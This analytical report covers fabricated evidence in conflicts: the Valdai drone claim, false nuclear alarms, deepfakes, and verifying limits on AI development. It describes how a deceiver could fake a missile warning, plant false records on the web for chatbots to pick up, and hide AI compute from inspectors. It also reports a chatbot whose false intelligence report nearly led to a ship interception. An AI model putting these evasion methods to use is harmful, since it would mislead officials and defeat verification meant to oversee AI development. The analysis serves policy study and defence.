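Governments without good satellites of their own are in a weaker position because they buy much of their satellite imagery. In 2025 the United States temporarily stopped supplying Ukraine with unclassified commercial images. During the Iran war, Iranian weapons struck American bases in six Gulf states, and the most quoted public count of the damage relied on images from Iran and a European civilian programme. Kelevitch writes that officials in Riyadh are now asking what a state must own before it can claim to see events for itself. New satellites would help only if their owner also controlled the ground stations and the archive, since Planet's satellites kept photographing Iran throughout the months when the company's customers could not get the images.

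## Evidence offered for a disputed attack: Russia's Valdai claim

A forged picture of a burning base misleads mainly the public, but a government that wants to justify retaliation or change another government's policy may need evidence that officials will accept. On 29 December 2025, Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 drones to attack one of President Putin's residences, and three days later it gave an American officer part of a drone as proof. Russia retaliated even though US intelligence, according to press reports, had concluded before the handover that Ukraine had not targeted the residence.

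### From accusation to retaliation

On 28 December President Zelensky of Ukraine met President Trump in Florida to discuss an American plan to end the war. The next day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Ukrainian drones had flown at Putin's lakeside residence near Valdai, between Moscow and St Petersburg, and that air defences had stopped them. He said Russia would strike back and revise its position in the peace talks. Putin told Trump about the alleged attack by telephone, and Trump told reporters he was "very angry". Zelensky called the accusation "another lie" and said Russia was "looking for a pretext" for new attacks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *CIA rejects Putin's claim of Ukrainian attack on his residence*.

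On 30 December Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia would provide no evidence, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to share evidence of alleged Ukrainian drone strike* reported. Peskov also described the attack as directed against Trump and his peace efforts.

A day later the Defence Ministry did publish evidence: a map of the drones' supposed routes, a video of wreckage and an interview with a resident who described hearing air defences. That evening The Wall Street Journal reported, citing an unnamed American official, that the CIA had found no attack on the residence. Ukrainian forces had instead aimed at a military site in the same region but far from Valdai, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Finds Ukraine Did Not Attack Putin’s Valdai Residence*.

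On 1 January 2026 the ministry said that specialists had extracted a "flight mission file" from one drone, and that the decoded route ended at the residence. Admiral Igor Kostyukov, the head of Russian military intelligence, then gave a US military attaché what he called the drone's navigation controller. "We presume that this measure will do away with any questions," he said in a video quoted in StratNews Global's *Drone Data Sparks Clash Over Alleged Attack On Putin*.

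On 4 January, Trump told reporters, "We don't believe that happened, now that we've been able to check" (Superville and Madhani, 2026, *Trump rejects Russian claim that Ukraine targeted Putin's residence in drone strike*). The accusation influenced Trump most before Russia had offered any evidence. By the day Russia published its map, he was sharing a newspaper editorial that mocked the claim.

On 9 January Russia fired dozens of missiles and hundreds of drones at Ukraine. They included an Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry several warheads and that Russia had used in combat only once before. Russia's Defence Ministry called the strike a response to the "terrorist attack" on the residence, in a statement quoted in Reform.news' *Russia’s Defense Ministry Says It Struck Ukraine With Oreshnik Missile*. The bombardment killed four people in Kyiv and cut off heating to about half the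 city's housing, according to the mayor, cited in Mediazona's *Oreshnik, act 2* (2026).

### What people near Valdai heard

A large drone attack usually leaves evidence that doesn't depend on a ministry releasing it, such as phone videos, fires and announcements by local officials. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the war daily, found no such evidence for Valdai in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 30, 2025* (2025). It also noted that people around Valdai had heard neither drones nor air defences that night, although they usually hear the air defences even during distant strikes. Fourteen residents of a nearby town told the independent outlet Mozhem Obyasnit much the same, according to Kyiv Post's *Moscow Vows to Provide Evidence After US Rejects Claim*.

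The quiet counts against Russia's claim because a dozen air-defence systems firing at dozens of drones would probably have woken people nearby. Russia had increased the number of systems around Valdai from two to twelve since 2022, according to Charter 97 (2025), citing ISW. The Russian opposition outlet Sota went further and called a strike on the residence "technically impossible". That is too strong, since heavy defences make a hit unlikely but do not prevent an attempt, and Russia never said that a drone got through.

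Russia's own figures also conflict. Lavrov said 89 drones were shot down over the Novgorod region, where Valdai lies, but the Defence Ministry had reported only 47 in total for that night, according to RBC-Ukraine. The ministry's later map showed about 50 of the 91 falling hundreds of miles to the south, leaving about 41 for Novgorod, fewer than half of Lavrov's number. The ministry did not explain how it knew that drones destroyed near the Ukrainian border had been heading for Valdai.

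The American account has gaps too. The CIA declined to comment and published no evidence, so the public knows its assessment only through officials who spoke to reporters. The Journal's report placed the real target "far from Valdai", but Mediazona's summary placed it near the residence. Trump said "something happened nearby". If Ukrainian drones did fly towards a military site in the region, Russia could have collected real wreckage containing a real route, and anyone wanting to incriminate Ukraine would have had to change only the destination.

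### What a navigation file can prove

A long-range drone typically follows a list of waypoints, each with a latitude and longitude, that its operators load into its controller before launch. Anyone who recovers the controller intact can read the list and may be able to rewrite it. A list that ends at Putin's residence could therefore come from a real attack or from a forger.

The digital signatures that protect monitoring sensors would help little here. They work when the sensor's owner wants outsiders to be able to check its readings. A Ukrainian drone belongs to the accused and ends up with the accuser, and neither side could be trusted to supply the key needed to check a signature.

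The controller's parts and serial numbers might still show that it came from a Ukrainian drone, and its memory might show when someone last wrote to it. A flight log, if the drone kept one, would be more useful than a list of waypoints. Forging a log is possible but much harder than changing a pair of coordinates, because hours of second-by-second readings of acceleration, air pressure and satellite reception would have to agree with that night's weather, with Russian jamming and with any radar tracks the Americans held.

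Even if genuine, the file would describe only one drone's route. Kostyukov said that data from "the drones" had confirmed the target, but the video showed the handover of only one controller, which Russia had chosen. The file could not show how many other drones had the same destination, or whether the Ukrainians believed Putin was there.

The file should only slightly change the mind of an outsider who thinks the attack is as likely as not, as some hypothetical numbers show. If Russia would produce such a file 95 times in 100 after a real attack and perhaps 70 times in 100 after an invented one, the file raises the chance of an attack from 50 percent to only 58. The missing footage, considered by itself, has a larger effect. If there would be no footage 5 times in 100 after a real attack and 95 times in 100 after an invented one, its absence lowers the chance from 50 percent to 5. Some Russian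 regions forbid people to post such footage, so it may be missing more often after a real attack, but even at 30 times in 100 the chance would fall to 24 percent.

### The "dirty bomb" of October 2022

Russia had made a more dangerous accusation three years earlier. On 23 October 2022 Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to say that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb. Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov said the next day that two Ukrainian organisations were in the "final stage" of building it and that Kyiv would explode it and blame Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022). He added that Russian forces were preparing to operate in a radioactive environment.

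Russia's foreign ministry illustrated the charge on Twitter with a photograph of supposed radioactive material. The Slovenian government's *Radioactive waste in Slovenia is stored safely* (2022) identified the photograph as a 2010 picture that Slovenia's nuclear waste agency used in presentations. The agency confirmed to DW that it showed a plastic bag of smoke detectors. Ukraine also invited the IAEA to inspect the places Russia had named, and in early November the inspectors reported no sign of undeclared nuclear work there. Ukraine could rebut this charge by opening its own buildings to inspectors, but it could not do the same at Valdai because Russia controlled the site.

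The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim within a day and warned Russia not to use it as a pretext. It is still unclear what Russia wanted from the claim. Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian specialist in nuclear policy, argues that Putin was preparing to justify the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. According to Drollette's (2026) summary of this account in *Introduction*, Putin wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops retreated across the Dnipro from Kherson. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which published the article, reports that Sinovets thinks the world came very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis.

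Lachlan MacKenzie is less sure in CSIS's *Six Days in October*, and lists five possible explanations: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, a sincere fear of a Ukrainian bomb, a message to Russians at home, and a distraction. These can overlap, and MacKenzie thinks open sources cannot settle which is right. The veiled threat looks weaker than some of the others because Russia made no clear demand and American officials saw no unusual movement of its nuclear forces. The dates also fit Sinovets's account only partly. Russia's warnings stopped abruptly on 28 October, but by MacKenzie's chronology the retreat from Kherson city ended on 9 November, so the troops spent the last 12 days without the cover of those warnings.

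If the fear was sincere, Western governments mistook it for a planned pretext, though they were right that there was no bomb. MacKenzie therefore advises them to avoid military gestures that a frightened opponent could take as confirmation of its fear. In 2022 these governments responded almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy, which made sense under any of the five explanations.

Russia has continued to make such accusations. In February 2026, one of its intelligence services said that France and Britain were considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons, which all three countries denied (*Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims*, Arms Control Today, 2026).

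An accusation about the future is hard to refute because, if no bomb explodes, the accuser can say the warning prevented it. The same difficulty had arisen eight months earlier, when the United States accused Russia of planning to fake an attack.

### Exposing a pretext in advance

On 3 February 2022 American officials said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses, actors playing mourners and images of wrecked buildings, as an excuse to invade. When a reporter asked State Department spokesman Ned Price for evidence, Price replied that the declassified statement was the evidence. Two weeks later Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave the UN Security Council a longer list of possible pretexts, including a staged bombing in Russia, an invented mass grave and a fake drone strike on civilians.

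The disclosures did not prevent the war, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The film that officials had described never appeared. Exposure may have made it useless, Russia may have dropped the plan for other reasons, or the intelligence may have been wrong. The invasion confirmed Washington's main warning, but it did not show that the claim about the film was correct.

Cruder fabrications did appear. On 18 February the leaders of two Russian-backed territories in eastern Ukraine released videos announcing an emergency evacuation because of an imminent Ukrainian attack, but the files' metadata showed they had recorded them two days earlier. Bellingcat examined pictures of supposed victims of a Ukrainian roadside bomb and found that one skull had cuts consistent with an autopsy, which suggested that someone had placed a corpse at the scene. Advance warning probably helped expose these fabrications,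 because journalists were already looking for staged incidents.

People directly involved disagree about the wider effect. William Burns, defending a policy he had helped to run as CIA director, has argued that the disclosures denied Putin the false stories he had used before and helped to unite the allies. But at least one close ally, France, was not convinced by the warnings. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had predicted an invasion, while French intelligence had thought the cost would deter Russia.

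The strongest argument for disclosure is that it made Russia's later stories less believable abroad and did little diplomatic harm. But it can reveal how a government obtained the information. A government will also lose credibility if it publishes too many warnings that never come true, and a dishonest one could falsely claim that a rival is preparing a pretext as easily as it could invent an attack.

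### Whether false evidence starts wars

The best-known fabricated attacks came after the decision to fight. On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Polish insurgents seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, broadcast a short message in Polish and left behind the body of a man the police had arrested the day before. Earlier that day, Hitler had signed the order to invade Poland. On 22 August he had told his generals that he would provide a propaganda reason for the war and that it did not matter whether anyone believed it. Britain and France did not believe it, and they declared war on 3 September.

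On 26 November 1939 the Soviet Union said that Finnish artillery had killed four of its soldiers at Mainila, a village near the border. Finland answered that its guns were out of range and proposed a joint inquiry. Moscow refused and invaded four days later with an army it had been assembling for weeks. The historian Pavel Aptekar later found no such casualties in the daily reports of Soviet units in the area.

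Both wars would probably have started even without a fabricated attack. Such a pretext gives soldiers and the public at home a reason to fight, and may give undecided governments an excuse to stay out. It does little to persuade the leader who orders it, because that leader knows it is false.

False evidence can change a decision if the people making it believe the evidence. On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack, based mostly on radar and sonar. Within hours the commander at the scene, Captain John Herrick, warned that bad weather and an overeager sonar operator might explain many of the reports, and advised a full evaluation before further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that night. On 7 August Congress authorised the use of force, with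 only two senators voting against.

The second attack almost certainly never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, concluded in a study released in 2005 that the agency's staff had mishandled the intercepts and left out most of those that contradicted the report. He thought they were covering up an honest mistake rather than trying to start a war.

Historians still dispute how much the mistake mattered. Johnson's officials had drafted a congressional resolution months earlier, so they were waiting for an occasion to use it. But nothing suggests that Johnson would have bombed North Vietnam that night without the report. The false report probably determined the date of the strikes and helped produce the lopsided vote for the resolution. It is much less clear that the report caused the larger war, since sustained bombing began only in 1965, after further attacks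 on Americans.

Three cases are too few to tell how often this happens, and the record is biased. Historians know about Gleiwitz largely because Germany lost and one of the SS men, Alfred Naujocks, gave a sworn statement for the Nuremberg trials. If a forgery did change a rival's decision, historians might still believe the attack was genuine. Still, fabricated evidence has rarely been enough by itself to push a reluctant government into war, and it is more dangerous when leaders already want to act and have little time.

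As a justification for Russia's own actions, the Valdai claim resembles the pretexts of 1939. Russia had already bombed Ukrainian cities for almost four years and fired an Oreshnik, and it retaliated after Washington had rejected the claim. But Russia may also have made the claim to change someone else's decision. Lavrov linked it to the peace talks from the start, and Putin told Trump about it personally. If the aim was to turn Trump against Ukraine, it worked for about two days.

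### Cheaper evidence and better checks

Russia's public case over Valdai consisted of a map, a few videos and a piece of hardware. By the summer of 2026, Russian units and media were producing far more footage for another kind of false claim, that Russian soldiers had taken places they had not. In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, Bern (2026), who works for ISW, counted at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos in three months that showed soldiers in such places, often raising flags. Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of the videos with high confidence and traced some to the publicly available video generators Sora and Seedance. Bern found that Ukraine still controlled most of the places at the end of August.

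Investigators usually check such a video by matching its buildings and roads to satellite images. These videos can pass that test because they show invented soldiers on a real street. Bern also warns that detection software increasingly misses the newer ones, although visible errors remain common.

Some of the footage coincided with diplomacy. On 3 July Putin held a televised meeting with commanders who greatly exaggerated their gains in the town of Kostyantynivka. At least four suspect videos of soldiers waving flags there appeared that day and the next. A Kremlin aide said Putin stressed the town's capture in a call with Trump on 4 July. The timing suggests coordination but does not prove it, since units eager to please could have made the videos on their own.

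Such units may also be deceiving Moscow. In December 2026 the analyst Rob Lee said that Russia had dismissed a regiment commander for presenting AI-altered videos as proof of advances, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains*. ISW could not confirm this but considers false reporting to superiors common in the Russian army. If the account is true, Russia has been using fabricated victories to plan its operations as well as spreading them abroad.

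A forger with a video generator can fake an attack using a written prompt and perhaps some genuine footage of the place, whereas the fabricators of 1939 needed guns, uniforms, a corpse and people who might later talk. The forger can also produce many clips of the same invented event, from different angles and with the same weather, before officials have finished checking the first. This weakens the old rule of thumb that many matching accounts are hard to fake. Suppose each clip is ten times as likely to exist if the attack was real as if it was not. Ten independent clips would together multiply the odds of a real attack by ten billion, but if one person generated all ten, they count for no more than the first. A forger could also add false position data, like the warship tracks off Crimea. A third party could use such forgeries to try to start a fight between two nuclear powers.

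AI also makes checking faster. Software can search thousands of hours of video for the original version of an altered clip, translate local people's posts, and compare a claimed strike with satellite images and records of fires. But the strongest objections to the Valdai claim needed no AI. Reporters phoned nearby residents, and analysts added up the ministry's numbers. A forger who invents a witness to explosions still cannot easily stop the real neighbours from saying that the night was quiet. The reporters' and analysts' checks took days, and Trump had almost a week between the accusation and his final rejection of it.

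## False data in nuclear attack warning

President Trump took almost a week to reject Russia's story about Valdai, but a president warned of incoming nuclear missiles has only minutes to judge whether the warning is real. Early-warning systems, the networks of satellites, radars and computers that detect missile launches, have falsely reported attacks, most famously in the United States in November 1979 and in the Soviet Union in September 1983. Both alarms were accidents, but someone trying to fake an attack would have to defeat the checks that exposed them as false.

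### An exercise on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in a top-secret memo, declassified in 2013, that a test scenario had entered the live warning display (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The system then sent the false warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, because it was designed to forward warnings automatically.

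NORAD's operators could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. But the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of the nuclear bomber and missile force also received data directly from the sensors. Within 60 seconds, officials there noticed that the launch-detection satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing, which did not fit a real attack. In under six minutes, an emergency conference ruled that the attack was false. Nobody called the next level of conference, which would have included the president.

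The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board. No nuclear-armed aircraft moved. In a well-known story from Robert Gates's memoir, a phone call woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m., and he was a minute away from phoning Carter. Notes that Brzezinski's assistant made at the time, published in 2020, cast doubt on whether Brzezinski received that 3 a.m. call.

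Brown concluded that the safeguards had worked, and the timings support him. But he was defending his own department, and he was too confident in the fix. He told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, during a test of a radar not yet in service, a simulated target was mistaken for a real one and NORAD convened another conference (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *False Events*, 1980). In June 1980 a 46-cent computer chip apparently failed and put 2s in place of 0s in messages that normally reported "000" missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, and commanders then called off the alert because the sensors showed nothing unusual.

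### Two kinds of sensor and a few minutes

Under a rule called dual phenomenology, American commanders look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engine soon after launch, and ground radars detect radio echoes from the missile itself later in its flight. A glint of sunlight can look like an engine in satellite data, but it produces no radar echo.

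The second check takes time because a radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. The National Security Archive gives these warning times for American systems of the 1960s and 1970s:

| Sensor | What it detects | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Engine heat after launch | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Long-range radars | Approaching missiles | About 15 minutes |
| Coastal radars | Missiles from submarines off North America | 3 to 7 minutes |

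Waiting for radar therefore uses up 10 to 15 of the roughly 30 minutes that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Officials must then assess the attack, reach the president and leave time to send and carry out an order. In Gates's account, Brzezinski thought Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide. If a submarine fired from close to the coast, radar might give no more than three to seven minutes of warning in total, and the 1979 conference took almost six minutes to reach its verdict.

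The minutes matter because the United States and Russia can both launch on warning, firing their missiles before the incoming ones land. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that when American planners adopted this option in the late 1970s, they weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was under way. A president can instead wait until a warhead has exploded. Waiting removes most of the doubt, but the country may lose its land-based missiles and some of its leaders.

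The two sensors are independent only until their data reach the same computer. In both 1979 and June 1980, a fault in the computers that combined or passed on the reports could have made the sensors appear to agree, but data taken directly from the sensors exposed the error.

### Petrov's five missiles

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, alarms went off in a bunker near Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). His satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Relations with the West were very tense. NATO was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and that month the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

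No Soviet counterpart to Brown's memo is public, so the story depends largely on Petrov's later interviews. An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, and Petrov decided in under five minutes that it was false. He thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars detected nothing (Physics Today, *Nuclear false alarm*). A satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

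Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* says Petrov reported the warning to his superiors as a false alarm. Some accounts say he kept it from them, but that fits less well with the fact that the alert had already gone out. The radars probably played a smaller part in his decision than most retellings suggest. In the first five minutes, missiles from the United States would still have been below the radars' horizon, so the lack of radar detections was only weak evidence of a false alarm. Petrov relied first on his idea of how the Americans would start a war, and the radars confirmed his judgment later.

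### What a deceiver would change

A deceiver would correct the mistakes that showed these alarms were false. The fake data would have to show hundreds of missiles instead of five, and the direct sensor data would have to match the combined display. Each false launch would also need radar echoes several minutes later, at the right position and speed. This would require access to several closed military networks at once. Disabling the radars would be easier. Nobody could then confirm or refute the satellite warning, and a real attacker might well start by disabling the radars too.

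A deceiver could also launch a real rocket. Satellites and radars would correctly agree that it had been launched, but they would not reveal its purpose. In January 1995, Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket whose path resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crews had not received the notice, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin.

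Frequent small alarms could also erode operators' trust, as decoys can erode the trust of imagery analysts. After the 1979 incident, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

A state would seldom want a rival to believe it was launching a nuclear attack, because the rival might fire first, but a third party risks less by creating that false impression.

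### Provocation by a third party

Cold War strategists feared catalytic nuclear war, in which a small nuclear power would deliberately provoke a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. It never happened. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that AI and cyberattacks make it more plausible, because whoever provokes the war no longer needs a nuclear weapon.

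Johnson offers three fictional scenarios. In the first, a group attacks the computer networks of two rival states so that each blames the other. In the second, someone floods social media with false satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers moving, and its rival strikes first. In the third, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of a second state's commanders plotting an attack and leak it into a third state's AI-assisted intelligence system.

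Johnson's real example is much milder and stopped far short of a launch. In 2016 a website published a crude fake report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded with a veiled nuclear threat, reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

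All three scenarios require a government to attack before confirming what it saw. Johnson accepts that software might expose the fake, or that the accused state might reassure its rival through private channels. The argument is more convincing for India and Pakistan than for the United States and Russia, because missiles between the two neighbours could arrive within minutes and neither is known to have a network of warning satellites comparable to the American or Russian ones.

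### How a fake could reach the decision

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how false information could affect a nuclear decision. An AI that interprets warning data could report an attack that is not real. Its developers would have no recordings of a large nuclear missile attack to train it on, so they would have to use missile tests, space-tracking data and simulations. People with average knowledge of AI also tend to defer to its answers instead of checking them.

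False information can also reach officials from outside the warning system. Dumbacher writes that officials who receive an alarm also look for context, and may check foreign leaders' statements, news reports and social media. The president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and a fake video could persuade him or her that a Russian missile test was the start of an attack.

Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command, except for simple tasks and support work such as cybersecurity. She suggests possibly requiring presidents to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or to give intelligence officers time to check the information behind it. She thinks the United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because it could still retaliate after being hit. This is a strong argument for waiting, but it is weaker for a country with a small arsenal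 that one attack might destroy.

Herbert Lin of Stanford University is more concerned with volume. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, he argues that language models let far more people produce convincing false material in enormous quantities. Analysts must treat each plausible false lead as potentially meaningful, which leaves them less time to think (Genetic Literacy Project, *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*). This could harm a state even if its analysts eventually rejected every fake.

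Lin describes three hypothetical crises, one in Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one in Europe after a NATO exercise (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The European crisis has a precedent in Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that simulated preparations for nuclear strikes. A deceiver can exploit an exercise because the troop movements are real and only their purpose has to be faked. Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic have since argued that existing AI could also speed up escalation and worsen leaders' blind spots (Slovic and Lin, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, 2026).

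### Closed sensors and open news

The main reply is that a launch decision rests on dedicated military sensors. A fake video posted online would not make a missile appear on NORAD's screens, and it would conflict with data from satellites and radars that had detected nothing. This reply is convincing for a large surprise attack on the United States or Russia. Neither false alarm refutes it, since the sensors exposed the first and confirmed Petrov's doubts about the second.

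This argument is less convincing when the sensors are right but the meaning of what they detect is unclear, as with the Norwegian rocket. Leaders then have to judge intentions, partly from news, diplomacy and intelligence reports, which are much easier to corrupt than a closed sensor.

Fabricated evidence can make a later alarm much more convincing. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as at any other time. If leaders put the chance of an attack at one in a million before the alarm, it raises their estimate to only about one in 1,000. If a week of fabricated evidence has already convinced them that the chance is one in 1,000, the same alarm raises their estimate to about 50 percent.

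The two historical cases fit this only partly. In 1979, officials were sceptical from the start because tensions were low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The National Security Archive, however, describes relations as already strained. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks officials might have launched bombers if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. But Petrov dismissed his alarm in one of the tensest months of the Cold War, so tension alone does not determine whether people believe an alarm.

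A state's response to a false alarm can also alarm its rival. In 1980, journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw the American bombers preparing and raised their own alert. An unnamed US defence official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

False information has already nearly caused a military confrontation by this weaker route. In spring 2026, during the Iran war, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write this up as a standard intelligence report (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

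An AI error nearly led U.S. forces to intercept a Chinese ship, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN's account comes from four people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not comment. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That goes too far, because boarding a merchant ship is several steps from a nuclear exchange. There is no sign that a rival planted the error, but a rival who knew that analysts relied on chatbots in this way could put false shipping records on the public web for a chatbot to find.

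Such a crisis could be harder to end if leaders doubt what they see and hear through digital channels. A leader who phones a rival to explain that a launch was only a test needs the rival to believe that the voice is real. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads the same command, said in August 2026 that AI fakery was undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026).

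### What experiments have tested

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how fabricated media change people's decisions about a nuclear alarm. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* describes the closest, a company's test that put deepfakes into realistic military scenarios and found that even experienced war planners were susceptible. The report gives no sample size or effect size, so the result shows only that some planners can be fooled. In a simulation in early 2026, three AI models played national leaders in a nuclear crisis (Irregular Warfare Center). This tested how models behave when they are in charge, but not how a human leader would respond to false evidence.

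A better test would give nuclear officers the same ambiguous alarm, show a fabricated video to a randomly chosen half, and compare the share of each group that recommended a higher alert. If the video raised that share from 10 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the effect. Few governments would lend 400 officers to such a study, and students would be a poor substitute.

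### What governments have agreed

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran Project Maven, sees a growing international consensus on this. But only just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly stated that they intended to keep human control by June 2025, according to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call the progress modest and add that nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

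That makes an AI error inside the American warning system less likely for now, but it puts more AI into the intelligence that leaders would use to interpret an alarm. The promises do not clearly cover this use of AI. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for a November 2025 conference, Lin (2025) asked whether a "human in the loop" must also assess the warning data or only make the final decision. A president whose only information came from screens run by a chatbot could still give the order personally and keep the promise. Other governments could not reliably tell how much of the assessment had been left to software.

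## Verifying limits on AI development

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons covers only one use of AI. Some researchers propose broader agreements that would limit the development of the most powerful AI systems, with inspectors and instruments to check compliance. No such agreement is in force, so the evidence on how states could cheat comes from laboratory tests and from researchers who look for weaknesses in the proposals.

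### What an agreement could limit

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Chips are easier to count than ideas or software, so most proposals limit computing power. Some would cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set strict ceilings, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

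The choice of ceiling determines how large a secret site a cheat would need. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that rate, reaching each ceiling would take this long:

| Ceiling (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
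| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

An agreement could also limit chip production, require safety tests before a model's wide release, or restrict what data centres may do. A more modest agreement would only require advance notice. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines the United States and China declaring every training run above a set size, so that neither surprises the other. Even then, inspectors would have to find a secret run before it ended, because the cheating state could copy the finished model and hide the copies.

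### What outsiders can see

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously and has to shed the same amount of heat, so it usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Four misses in one study do not establish a firm detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better.

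Electricity records have the same weakness. A steady load suggests a data centre, but cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. A state could therefore disguise a data centre by registering it as a mine.

Chips are easier to trace because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the about 20.2 million such chips worldwide to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller effort would still leave around a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively concealed its sites, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. By the table above, 10,000 hidden chips could exceed a ceiling of 10^25 in a month, and 100,000 could exceed even the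 loosest ceiling within a year.

### Six layers of checks

Two reports examine how inspectors could check what the chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for checks that can back each other up.

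Baker and colleagues say inspectors need to establish four things: that developers did the work they declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would detect a secret run in a known data centre 95 percent of the time but a hidden site only 40 percent of the time, a sensible cheat builds the hidden site, so the real detection rate is 40 percent. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first.

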